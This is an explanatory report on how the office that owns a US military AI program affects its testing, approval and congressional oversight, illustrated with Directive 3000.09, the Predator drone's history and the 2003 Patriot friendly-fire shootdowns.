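# How the institutional home of military AI programs shapes their testing and oversight

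## How the United States tests and approves military AI

The armed forces and intelligence agencies of the United States use artificial intelligence to find objects in satellite and drone imagery, sort reports, plan operations and guide weapons. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the Defense Department in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the audit office of Congress. No single office tests or approves all of the military and intelligence systems. Each program has an institutional home, meaning the office or agency that owns it, and each home has its own budget, purchasing rules, legal authority and working habits. Programs often move from one home to another, and a move can change who tests the system, who may refuse it and who is accountable when it fails.

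Most of the checks on military AI systems predate those systems. Congress and the Defense Department wrote them for rifles, armored vehicles and missiles, and later added one set of checks for weapons that choose their own targets and another for AI in general.

### Developmental and operational testing

The developer or the government office that runs the program conducts developmental testing. Engineers expect to find faults and fix them, and they check that the system meets its specification, for example that a sensor detects an object of a given size at a given distance. Operational testing comes later. Ordinary soldiers or sailors use the system in realistic conditions, against an opponent who interferes, so that testers can learn whether the unit can do its job with the system. A system that meets its full specification can still fail this test, for example because a tired crew cannot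 use it in the rain.

Congress came to distrust the military services as judges of their own equipment, and in 1983 it created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational testing from outside the program offices. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group that campaigns for the office, traces the law to rifles that jammed in Vietnam and to the embarrassing trials of an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York. In 1986, after unrealistic survivability tests of the Bradley armored vehicle, Congress added live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to learn whether its crew would survive. Live-fire testing has little bearing on software, while developmental and operational testing are highly relevant to it but fit it awkwardly.

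### What changes when the system learns

An image-recognition model learns its behavior from its training examples, and its results depend on where people use it, whereas a rifle of a tested design will work next year much as it did in testing.

Take an invented tool that marks mobile missile launchers in drone video. Testers show it 1,000 vehicles, half of them launchers. It finds 475 of the 500 launchers and mistakes 10 of the 500 other vehicles for launchers, so 475 of its 485 alerts are right, or 98 percent. Now a unit runs it over a road network with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. With exactly the same error rates the tool finds 95 launchers and flags 198 trucks, and only about a third of its alerts are right. If *s* is the share of launchers it finds, *f* the share of other vehicles it wrongly flags and *p* the share of launchers among all vehicles, the fraction of correct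 alerts is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Only *p* differs between the range and the road. In practice, snow, a new camera, or an enemy who parks decoys would change *s* and *f* too.

Test results also depend on the user. An operator with ten seconds may reject none of the 198 trucks, even though an analyst with an hour and a second source of information will reject many. Each update makes the system partly new, since a model retrained on winter imagery can get worse at desert imagery. A test result therefore applies only to one version, in one setting, with one kind of user. Repeated trials and monitoring in the field catch more of these differences than one large trial before production, the classic form of operational testing.

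The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior" and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. After the first operational test, any further changes must be checked to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features, and the organization that owns the system must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. Some of the wording fits older control software better than learned models. The directive ties its extra tests to new "operating states" of the weapon, such as a new mode between searching and firing. Retraining an image model can change the mistakes it makes in each state without adding a new one, so testing of AI has to rely mostly on the general requirement to recheck systems after changes.

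### Who can approve a system and who can stop it

The program manager controls the budget and schedule, commissions the developmental tests, and can hold back a version that fails them. The manager is also under pressure to deliver, which is the usual argument for having testers who work for someone else.

An authorizing official decides whether a computer system may run on a government network and accepts the security risk on the government's behalf. Nearly every AI tool needs this approval. The official considers intrusion, leaks and access, but leaves it to others to judge whether the tool can do its job, such as telling a launcher from a truck.

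Each service also has an operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is independent of the program offices. It runs the realistic trials and reports the results, but does not decide what to buy. DOT&E oversees these agencies. It approves the plans for operational and live-fire tests of major defense acquisition programs (those above cost thresholds set in law) and of any other programs designated for its oversight, and then evaluates the results. DOT&E cannot cancel a program, but a long-standing law gives it leverage. A major program may not move from a first small production run to full production until operational testing is complete and the director has reported on it to the secretary and to Congress.

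Before the department acquires or modifies a weapon, military lawyers check whether the weapon and its intended use are consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. A commander's legal adviser reviews particular strikes separately, at a different time.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), a post that has headed the Pentagon's central AI office since 2022, issues guidance on testing AI and oversees Responsible AI, the department's policy on making AI lawful, safe and reliable. According to GAO, the central office writes the guidance, while the services and agencies carry it out and find the people and money to do so. How much testing a tool receives under the policy will depend a good deal on which organization owns it.

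### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and rank potential targets and steer itself to the one the operator chose.

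The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most of these weapons also need two rounds of approval by senior officials. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in the department's policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision.

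The first review comes before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second most senior military officer) must verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or seek the operator's input. Test plans and a preliminary legal review must also be in place. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The reviewers must then verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, its operators are trained, the legal review is finished, and engineers have shown they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior.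 The directive sets no permitted error rate. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission.

This review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, for supervised systems that fire at objects such as incoming missiles to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack, or for weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The directive does not apply at all to cyber tools, mines, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. The deputy secretary may waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

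How a weapon is classified therefore matters a great deal, and it depends partly on how people choose to use the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, an Anduril drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but that operators have run with a person making the final decision on each target. The article also raises a harder case, in which a commander sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a specific target group, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is then uncertain whether a swarm that hunts them one by one is still attacking targets the commander selected.

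Outsiders cannot easily see how officials settle such questions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review process.

### What Congress has fixed and what the secretary can change

Federal law establishes DOT&E and requires it to oversee the operational testing of major programs. A secretary cannot abolish the office or this duty but can reduce its staff, as happened in 2025. Congress has also begun to require reporting on autonomous weapons by law. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, covers an enacted provision on notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09. The provision also extends an earlier section on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous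 weapons to include legal reviews. This gives Congress information about the approval process but does not guarantee that the process will continue. The other AI statutes described in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) are less closely related to testing and deal with skills, recruitment, and reviews of where the department could apply AI.

Department policy establishes the senior review, the Responsible AI program, most of the procedure for legal reviews of weapons, and the department's AI ethical principles, which the defense secretary adopted by memorandum in 2020. The law of war binds the United States regardless of department policy, but the country has not ratified the 1977 treaty that requires its members to review new weapons.

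Policy of this kind can change quickly. The department's chief information officer signed new procedures for AI-assisted software development on August 31, 2026, and they took effect eight days later (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In November, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo to reform the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, and then a "corrected copy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

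Directive 3000.09 has had two versions, issued in 2012 and 2023. The second added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought these changes made a vague process usable without adding major new limits. The directive stayed unchanged through 2025. On June 5, 2026, the president ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what safeguards would apply if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The deadline was September 3, so the review steps described above are from the 2023 version, and a later version may change them.

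Congress could protect the review by writing it into law, so that a secretary could not drop it by memo. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would do this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require records of how systems select targets, set up a repository of failures and near misses, and require DOT&E to judge whether these systems work in realistic conditions.

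### Four ways to buy

The department has several purchasing routes, and they differ in how much testing comes before ordinary use and in who sees the results.

| Route | Typical purchase | Testing before ordinary use | DOT&E's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major defense acquisition program | Expensive weapons, above cost thresholds in law | Developmental tests, then a full operational test; live fire where crews are at risk | Required by law |
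| Middle tier of acquisition | Prototypes and nearly mature products, within about five years | Developmental tests and a demonstration in operational conditions, scaled to the program | Only after designation |
| Software acquisition pathway | Software in frequent releases | Continuous, largely automated tests, with user trials spread across releases | Only after designation |
| Other transaction agreement | A prototype, under a contract exempt from most procurement rules | Whatever the agreement and the buying office specify | Depends on the program it serves |

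The last row is a type of contract that an office can use within any of the other three routes. There is a good case for the software pathway, since a team that releases every few weeks and tests each release may learn more about a changing model than a team that prepares for one large trial. But the program's own staff run most of those tests, and no outside report is required before a production decision.

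For weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, Directive 3000.09 requires realistic developmental and operational testing regardless of acquisition pathway, and it counts a prototype as fielded once troops use it in operations. The start of formal development is less clearly defined. For a major program, it begins at the decision point called Milestone B, and for others it begins after a preliminary design review at the end of an early risk-reduction phase. A software team that works in short releases may never hold such a review, which leaves room for disagreement about when the first senior approval is due.

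### Title 10 and Title 50

Federal law is organized into numbered titles. Title 10 mainly governs the armed forces, and Title 50 contains most of the law on intelligence activities, including covert action. People in Washington use "Title 10" and "Title 50" as shorthand for military and intelligence authority, each with its own set of overseers.

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees oversee Title 10 programs and receive DOT&E's reports. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee Title 50 activities, mostly in closed session. The appropriations committees fund both. Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and failure from inside the government. The Defense Department's inspector general covers the whole department, but its large intelligence agencies also have their own, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial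 imagery. The CIA has a separate inspector general, and another covers the intelligence community as a whole.

The division between defense and intelligence programs is blurry. NGA belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, and the same image model can serve both an analyst and a targeting cell. Still, a change of authority can remove a check entirely. Directive 3000.09 binds only the Defense Department, and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not apply to the CIA, which has taken an active part in using armed drones. NSPM-11, however, promotes common testing methods by ordering the secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit standardized ways of testing national security AI.

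### One tool, two buyers

Suppose two customers buy the launcher-finding tool. The first is the Army, which builds it into a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to hit. The project is expensive enough to be a major program, and the Army wants the munition to pick out launchers without a person's approval.

Because the munition selects its own targets, the Army must bring test plans and a preliminary legal review to the senior officials before formal development. The contractor and the program office then run developmental tests, and an authorizing official examines the software's security. Next, the Army's test agency has ordinary soldiers try the munition in an area where most vehicles are trucks, following a plan that DOT&E has approved. At this point, someone outside the program learns that two out of three alerts are wrong. The senior officials see the test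 results before the Army fields the munition, and DOT&E reports on them before full production.

The second customer is a combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field of warfare. It wants the same model, with the same weights, to put marks on a digital map in its operations center. Most of these commands buy through the contracting office of a service or agency, and this one buys a subscription through the software pathway. An officer looks at each mark and, if satisfied, passes the coordinates to an aircrew.

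The authorizing official still has to sign, and the vendor and the software office still test each release. Responsible AI policy applies to the extent that the owning office assigns staff to carry it out. The senior review does not apply, because the map does not fire weapons and an officer selects the target. The legal review of new weapons does not apply either. A lawyer in the operations center may examine a proposed strike, but that review does not cover the map's error rate. DOT&E has no automatic role, because the subscription costs far too little to be a major program and nobody has designated it for oversight. The command does not have to wait for a report from the service test agency, because no production decision depends on one.

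One reasonable defense of this result is that a person reviews each mark before a strike, and that a full operational test of every map layer would leave the command with software years out of date. This defense assumes that the person catches the wrongly marked trucks. An officer with time and other sources might catch nearly all of them, but perhaps few at the pace of a large air campaign. An operational test measures how many trucks officers catch under such conditions, and it is one of the checks that the second purchase no longer guarantees.

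CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis, argues that officials read the directive as covering the munition even though the lethal decision is moving into the software that directs it. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That wider definition would still exclude the map tool as long as the officer really decides. But the directive already lists cueing and ranking potential targets among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons, so if officials treated the map and the aircraft as parts of one weapon system, the testing duties would apply again, though the senior review would not. Those duties fall on the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defense agencies. Ordinary combatant commanders have to use a weapon consistently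 with its testing and approval, but that requirement helps little if nobody has tested the system as a weapon.

If the command later wants to connect the marks to an armed drone that attacks without waiting for the officer, the 2023 directive requires the commander to get the senior approvals before modifying or using the system that way. The connection might be one item in a routine software release, and the command's own staff would have to recognize that the change had created an autonomous weapon.

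## What theories of organization predict

The rules directly account for part of the difference between the Army's munition and the command's map. But two offices under identical rules may test differently because their staff see different evidence of failure and face different consequences for it. Sociologists and political scientists studied such differences long before military AI existed, and a program's history can support or contradict what their theories predict.

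### What managers can observe

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe their staff's daily work and whether they can observe its results. Managers in a tax office can observe both, since they can count the returns clerks process and the money that comes in. Army commanders in peacetime can watch soldiers train but cannot tell whether the training would win a war. In wartime, they lose sight of individual soldiers but soon learn whether they won a battle. Diplomats and police officers on patrol are the hardest to manage, because their superiors see little of the work and can seldom be sure of its effect.

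Wilson argues that managers rely on what they can observe. A missile interceptor crew learns within seconds whether the interceptor hit its target, but an analyst whose software picks out 20 reports from 500 may never learn what was in the other 480. Wilson's theory predicts that offices whose results are hard to observe will judge AI tools by the number of users, images processed or minutes saved, and will seldom measure errors in the field.

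### Who designs the office and who watches it

The losers of a vote in Congress have to live with the result, whereas people who dislike a business deal can walk away. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, argues that winning coalitions can therefore impose agencies that are "structurally stacked in their own favor". The winners also know that they may lose the next election. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, student notes on a 1989 essay by the same political scientist, they protect the new agency with rigid rules and a safe location in government. Opponents who win concessions ask for procedures that allow delay, ways for politicians to intervene, and "objective" assessments of the agency's decisions, and neither side is trying to design an agency that works well.

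This theory predicts that sponsors of a contested weapons program will try to move it to an office with fewer outside checks, beyond the testers' authority, and that opponents will respond with new reporting duties. Opponents also have a reason to demand independent tests, even if they care little about the data. Moe drew his examples from the regulation of consumer products, workplaces and pollution, where organized interests fight over the details. Zegart's *Flawed by Design* makes a related argument about the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council, and traces their weaknesses partly to the separation of powers and frequent elections.

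*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways Congress can watch an agency, called police patrols and fire alarms. In police patrols, legislators look for problems themselves through audits, inspections and hearings. With fire alarms, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions and complain, and then respond to the complaints. Fire alarms take less of legislators' time and win them grateful constituents, so Congress may have reasonable control over an agency it seems to neglect.

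Fire-alarm oversight depends on who can raise the alarm. Bawn notes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that alarms by definition come from groups the agency affects, which gives Congress a reason to doubt their reports. In military AI, many of the people affected cannot report problems. Those who live near a wrongly chosen target are usually foreigners with no representative in Congress, and the analysts who notice errors often cannot discuss them in public. Congress is therefore unlikely to correct a program that moves into a secret budget until there is a leak or a visible disaster, unless someone routinely inspects the program, as DOT&E does for those it covers.

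Attention from Congress seems to change agencies' behavior. *Congress in the Administrative State* examines more than 14,000 agency "infractions" and finds that those that led to hearings were 18.5 percent less likely to recur. However, committees tended to act when they could credibly threaten new legislation, so hearings without that threat might achieve less. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2013) surveyed federal executives and found that Congress has less influence relative to the White House when more committees are involved. Oversight could therefore be weaker for a tool with both military and intelligence users, because it falls under the committees for both Title 10 and Title 50.

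### Rules on paper

Organizations also adopt procedures because outsiders expect them. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that schools, hospitals and government offices gain money and legitimacy by having the right departments, certificates and policies, whether or not these improve the work. Because these formal structures often interfere with the work, organizations keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave professionals alone, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on performance. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which make it their goal to treat patients rather than cure them. They also note that a large defense contractor may get paid for following agreed procedures even if the product is ineffective.

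Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. Staff who trust one another's good faith may work hard behind the scenes to make the organization work. Inspection threatens that trust, so organizations tend to make inspections ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan also noticed that federal authorities liked to evaluate social programs that states and cities helped to run, but usually did not evaluate programs they fully controlled.

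This theory predicts that an office under pressure to use AI responsibly will readily produce boards, checklists and training courses that rarely delay a release. A skeptic can call any document ceremonial, so the useful evidence for a researcher is a version of the software that somebody held back or changed because of a review.

### Why accidents happen

Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, engineers had repeatedly found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets. The original design allowed for no such damage. Each time, they analyzed the damage and judged the remaining margin sufficient, and the shuttles kept flying, so past damage became the standard for judging new damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the normalization of deviance. Vaughan argues that the engineers and managers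 were mostly following NASA's procedures for accepting risk, which makes the pattern hard to spot from inside.

Vaughan's theory predicts that if an image model gives twice as many false alerts as its specification allows, and six months pass without a known disaster, the office will treat the higher rate as normal. Moving the program to a new institutional home might interrupt this drift, because newcomers ask why the rate is so high. It might also hide the drift, if the old specification doesn't move with the program.

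Charles Perrow put less weight on the habits of an office. His *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and whose failures spread before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices help less than designers hope, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Managers also face a dilemma, since surprising interactions call for operators who are free to improvise, while fast-spreading failures call for strict central procedures. Perrow doubted that an organization could provide both.

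Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s, thought that some organizations could run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. Carrier crews follow rank in routine work, but even a junior sailor who sees danger on the flight deck can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, report their own mistakes and treat near misses as warnings. Their account, known as high-reliability theory, predicts that a fast automated weapon will have far fewer accidents in a careful office than in a careless one. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory predicts a much smaller difference for the worst accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found enough close calls to favor Perrow, although no weapon had ever detonated by accident with a nuclear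 yield. Patriot air defense batteries, which are a closer comparison for AI because they are automated, shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

### A threshold for fielding

A small model can express what an office stands to gain or lose. Suppose an office gains *B* if it fields a system that works, loses *C* if it fields one that fails, and gets nothing if it waits. If *p* is the office's estimate of the probability that the system works, fielding pays on average when

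*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

In an invented example, a cautious office has *B* = 1 and *C* = 4, so its threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. An eager office has *B* = 3 and *C* = 1, so its threshold is 1/4, or 0.25. If both offices estimate *p* at 0.6, the eager one fields the system and the cautious one waits, even though they agree about the evidence.

Testing is also worth less to the eager office once a system looks promising. At *p* = 0.9, both offices would field the system if no further test were available. A perfect test would spare each office the expected loss from failure, (1 − *p*)*C*, which is 0.4 for the cautious office and 0.1 for the eager one. If the test's expense and delay amount to a loss of 0.2 for each office, only the cautious one will run it.

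Such costs affect how much programs test. In its *Annual Report FY2001* (2002), DOT&E complained that programs had to pay for both their own tests and the upkeep of the test ranges. Program managers responded by testing less, which raised the price of each remaining test.

In this model, *C* is only the loss to the office, which may be slight even when the loss to people on the ground is enormous. The estimate of *p* often comes from people who want to field the system. The model also leaves out that most systems work on some days and fail on others, that several officials share the decision, and that an office can field ten copies and learn from them before it buys a thousand. It is still useful for separating the effects of a program's institutional home from those of technology and war. A change of home mainly changes *B* and *C* for the people who decide, whereas better technology can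 raise *p* in any office, and a war can raise *B* in all of them.

### The Predator under several offices

The Predator drone first flew in 1994 as a technology demonstration under a Navy-led joint office. It had no modern AI, but several offices handled nearly the same aircraft within a few years, which allows a rough comparison between them.

When the Air Force took full control of the Predator drone program in 1998, it split responsibility between two organizations. Air Combat Command, which was in charge of the drone squadrons, managed the program and began to write formal requirements. The authority to buy and modify the aircraft went to Big Safari, a small office that had focused since the 1950s on special-purpose equipment, much of it secret. According to *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011), this office aimed for "the 80 percent solution" and was largely exempt from the usual requirements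 studies, milestone reviews, and developmental and operational testing.

In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, the Air Force gave Big Safari three weeks to fit the drone with a laser designator, which marks targets for bombs from other aircraft. Engineers adapted a turret made for Navy helicopters. On May 4 the laser marked its test targets correctly, but the drone's front landing gear collapsed on landing and the turret hit the runway. Eight days later a second drone marked targets for four bombs. Three hit, and the fourth missed because it malfunctioned. By May 23 two modified drones were in Bosnia, where crews kept testing the laser on flights they logged as training. On June 2, the day before Serbia agreed to peace terms, one drone marked a building for an American jet, which bombed it.

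Air Combat Command had refused to take responsibility for operating these two drones. Big Safari, an office in the same service, kept them on its own books, accepted the financial liability and borrowed crews. After the war the command removed the lasers and put them in storage because they were not an official requirement. In the model's terms, the command had little to gain from a device outside its requirements and would have had to answer for any crash.

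In June 2000 General John Jumper, the command's new head, told Big Safari to plan for arming the drone with the Army's Hellfire missile. The Air Armament Center, an Air Force office that develops munitions, had wanted to use the Predator to demonstrate a small bomb, but that bomb was six or seven years from production in quantity. Big Safari preferred a missile that manufacturers had already built in the thousands. The officer who briefed Jumper offered a nine-month schedule with medium technical risk and a three-month schedule with high risk. The three-month schedule would also disrupt the planned operational test of the unarmed version. Big Safari still faced some outside checks despite its exemptions. The Air Force might have needed approval from Congress for a new start, and a Pentagon committee had to decide whether an armed drone would count as a ground-launched cruise missile under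 a 1987 arms treaty.

CIA officials resisted a White House proposal to look for Osama bin Laden with Predators, partly because they did not want to pay, but the agency later agreed to contribute $2 million for 60 days of flights over Afghanistan. Big Safari got the job of conducting them. An armed Predator fired in combat for the first time on October 7, 2001, the first night of the Afghan war. Its crew sat in a control station in the parking lot of CIA headquarters, and General Tommy Franks, the military commander, gave the order.

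That mixed arrangement did not last. On February 4, 2002, a CIA Predator attacked a small group of men. The CIA believed they belonged to al-Qaeda, but Afghan villagers disputed this. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld later explained why the agency was operating armed drones outside Franks's chain of command, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *CIA operated pilotless spy planes over Afghanistan*.

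By then the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, had found the Predator "not operationally effective or suitable" in a report of October 2001. *Drone, Inc*, published by the campaign group CorpWatch, quotes this verdict along with a complaint about poor accuracy in locating targets. The Air Force's testers thought the program troubled but good enough for military use, according to Inside Defense. DOT&E relied on tests of the reconnaissance version from before the Afghan deployment, so its verdict did not cover the missile. But the armed drone had the same fragile airframe. AccessWDUN's *Pilotless spy plane plagued by shortcomings, despite Afghan successes* (2002) reported that one in eight of the Air Force's Predators had crashed within six months, and the Southeast Missourian reported that the drones could not take off in rain, snow, ice or fog. President Bush nonetheless requested 22 more Predators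 in his next budget.

DOT&E's report went to Congress but did not stop anyone from using the aircraft. The office has legal leverage over full production but not over a commander's use of aircraft he already has, and it has no authority over CIA operations. Its judgment of the aircraft may have been correct but still a poor guide to whether anyone should fly it. A drone that crashes often can be worth having when no pilot dies in the crash and the alternative is no surveillance.

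### Other explanations and the selection problem

Some of this would probably have happened under any office. The technology already existed, since the Navy had paired the same laser turret with the Hellfire on its helicopters. War created the demand. In 1996 the Pentagon opposed a House proposal to spend $10 million on testing guided weapons with drones, and the idea returned only with Kosovo and the hunt for bin Laden. Money seems to have mattered less, because the first estimate for fitting the missile was $485,000, although even small sums caused arguments. The pressure of war also continued after Big Safari's first projects. DOT&E's *MQ-9*, a 2007 assessment of a larger armed drone, found that the Air Force was fielding that aircraft too before realistic operational testing. But DOT&E was preparing a report to Congress on that early fielding, a check that applies within the Defense Department.

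Individual leaders are the hardest explanation to rule out. Air Combat Command had put the lasers in storage before Jumper arrived in early 2000. By May, with a new general but the same office and aircraft, it had announced that it wanted the lasers and weapons too. Whittle gives Jumper most of the credit, in a paper published by an institute that the Air Force Association founded to promote airpower. But Jumper also needed an office that could carry out the order within months, so the leader and the institutional home may both have been necessary.

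Comparisons of a program before and after a move also suffer from what statisticians call selection. Officials often move a program because it is already changing or because they want it to change. Representative Jerry Lewis and his allies on the House intelligence committee wanted the Predator in Big Safari because they admired the office's "rapid, flexible, and innovative" methods. If the work then sped up, some of the speed came from sponsors who might have found another way to get it. If Moe's theory is right, the problem is worse, because sponsors will choose a home partly for the checks it lacks.

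The comparison is also skewed because people remember the hurried programs that succeeded. DOT&E's annual report for 2001 also describes THAAD, a missile-defense system whose managers used the flexibility that acquisition reform had given them in a rush to field a prototype. The first six attempts to intercept a target failed, and the program lost several years.

The best evidence comes from cases where two offices handle the same system at nearly the same time, as with the stored lasers. A program's move is also informative when the reasons for it are unrelated to the program. Congress came close to making such a move when it abolished the Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office, which had paid for the Predator's development, and returned control of its drones to the services, although Lewis influenced that law too. For most programs, researchers have to rely on dates. If testing had already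 become less thorough before the move, the new home did not cause that decline.

### Five predictions

1. When two offices have similar evidence about a system, the one with more to gain from fielding it and less to lose from its failure will field it sooner and test it less. An eager office that waited for outside testers when no law required it to would count against this.

2. Offices that cannot easily observe results will track users, speed and volume instead of errors in the field. Regular error counts from a working intelligence tool, gathered after its release, would be contrary evidence.

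3. A program that moves into a more secret agency or budget will face less correction from Congress until a leak or a visible failure. The prediction fails if a committee working in closed session finds a serious fault by itself and forces a change, though the public might not hear of it for years.

4. Formal policies on responsible AI will spread faster than their effects on actual releases. Records of reviews that stopped, delayed or altered systems over the objections of their sponsors would weigh heavily against this.

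5. If a system runs for a long time without a known disaster, its office will come to accept errors that it once treated as faults. An office that tightened its limits or paused the system after a harmless near miss would contradict this and support high-reliability theory. Perrow's theory would remain in doubt until such offices had run fast, complex systems for many years, and a long record without a serious accident would count against it.

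## Patriot and Aegis: automated air defense in two services

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both detect aircraft and missiles by radar, use software to classify them, and can fire with little or no help from a person. Patriot batteries protect bases and troops on land, while Aegis runs on cruisers and destroyers and protects the ships around them. Each service bought its system as a major weapons program under largely the same federal laws. Neither system moved to a new owner, so this section compares two institutional homes rather than one program before and after a move. The two services trained their crews differently. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and researchers disagree about how much the training explains those shootdowns.

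### How Patriot engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where the crew works. When the radar picks up an object, the software classifies it, partly from its flight path, as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery also sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force controller above it gives permission to fire.

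Crews can run Patriot in two modes, described in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir and analysis by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defense. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and operators have few other ways to influence the engagement. They can also abort a missile in flight.

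Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where crews would rarely encounter friendly aircraft. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too quickly for a person to handle each step. The Army was delighted with the results and kept relying on automatic mode while cutting training and assigning less experienced people to crews. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this would end badly but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

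### The friendly-fire incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defense.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, a British Tornado bomber was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no answer and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men aboard.

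The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists several failures that preceded the shootdown. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on models from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq, and a descending jet could match them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and lacked a full picture of the air traffic. Army trainers had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived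 Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of software in military accidents, notes that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

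After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before anything fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, which blocked any shot until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, Patriot radars operating close together produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare to fire, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a Navy F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

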